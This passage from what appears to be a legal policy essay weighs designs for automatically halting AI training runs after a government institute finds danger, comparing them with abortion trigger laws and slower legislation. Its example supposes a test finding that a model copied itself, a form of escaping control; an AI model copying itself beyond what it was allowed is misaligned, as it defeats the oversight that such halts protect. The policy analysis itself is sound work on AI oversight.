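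The Institute would also be under pressure before it published anything. Wallace-Wolf imagines a state law that would end all welfare benefits if the Supreme Court overruled an unrelated precedent. He thinks this would put improper pressure on the justices, but that abortion trigger laws did not, because the power to ban abortion was itself at issue in *Dobbs*. A halt would likewise be closely related to the finding of danger that triggered it. But the Institute's staff would know that their signatures could cost the industry billions, and unlike the justices, they would not have lifetime appointments to protect them. This is a good reason to settle the test and the pass mark in advance, since it leaves less for anyone to influence.

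Supporters of a halt may answer that developers have already accepted the principle, but agreeing to stop by their own judgment is very different from agreeing that somebody else may decide. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes earlier pledges by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely and lacked safeguards. It adds that no company has taken meaningful steps to honour such pledges, which is too harsh on OpenAI after its pauses in the summer of 2026. A company that makes such a pledge still judges when the condition is met and can change its mind.

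The automatic design could also stop every large run in the country because of a false alarm. A better test might later show that the Institute's model had copied itself only because somebody had misconfigured a computer. The slower designs leave time to find such a mistake, but they also give a dangerous run time to finish if the alarm was correct.

One way to reduce both risks is to make the automatic halt short. It could start on publication and last fourteen days while a reviewer checked the test, then continue unless the reviewer published reasons for ending it. In the example, the run would stop on 5 March and could resume on 19 March if the finding was wrong. Courts do something similar when they block a law for a few days and then hold a fuller hearing. Fourteen days is a guess at how long it would take to repeat an AI test. The law would also soon lose support if there were repeated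 false alarms.

### Legislating after the event

Aceves and Wallace-Wolf would both prefer legislators to wait for the event and then vote. For AI, waiting would let legislators fit the rule to the danger that had appeared. It would also avoid most of the problems of certification, expiry and delegation, because an ordinary law with a fixed date doesn't need those provisions.

The drawback is that legislatures take time to act. Indiana passed its ban in August 2022, less than ten weeks after *Dobbs*, but South Carolina's legislature took almost eleven months to agree. In the example, the developer would finish its run less than six weeks after the finding. The record of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does not suggest that Congress would be quick, since TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive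 the bill when the new Congress meets in January. A frightening public finding might speed Congress up, and the pace of two state legislatures on abortion is weak evidence of how fast Congress would act on AI.

Congress could pass only the supporting rules now, including the Institute's right to evidence and a promise to vote on a halt within ten days of a finding. Kysar calls procedures that remove obstacles to a vote "veto bridges" and warns that they are unenforceable, so a later Congress could ignore the promise. Even if Congress voted within ten days, a developer close to finishing a training run could complete it before the vote, so the supporting rules would still need a short automatic halt on training while Congress decided.
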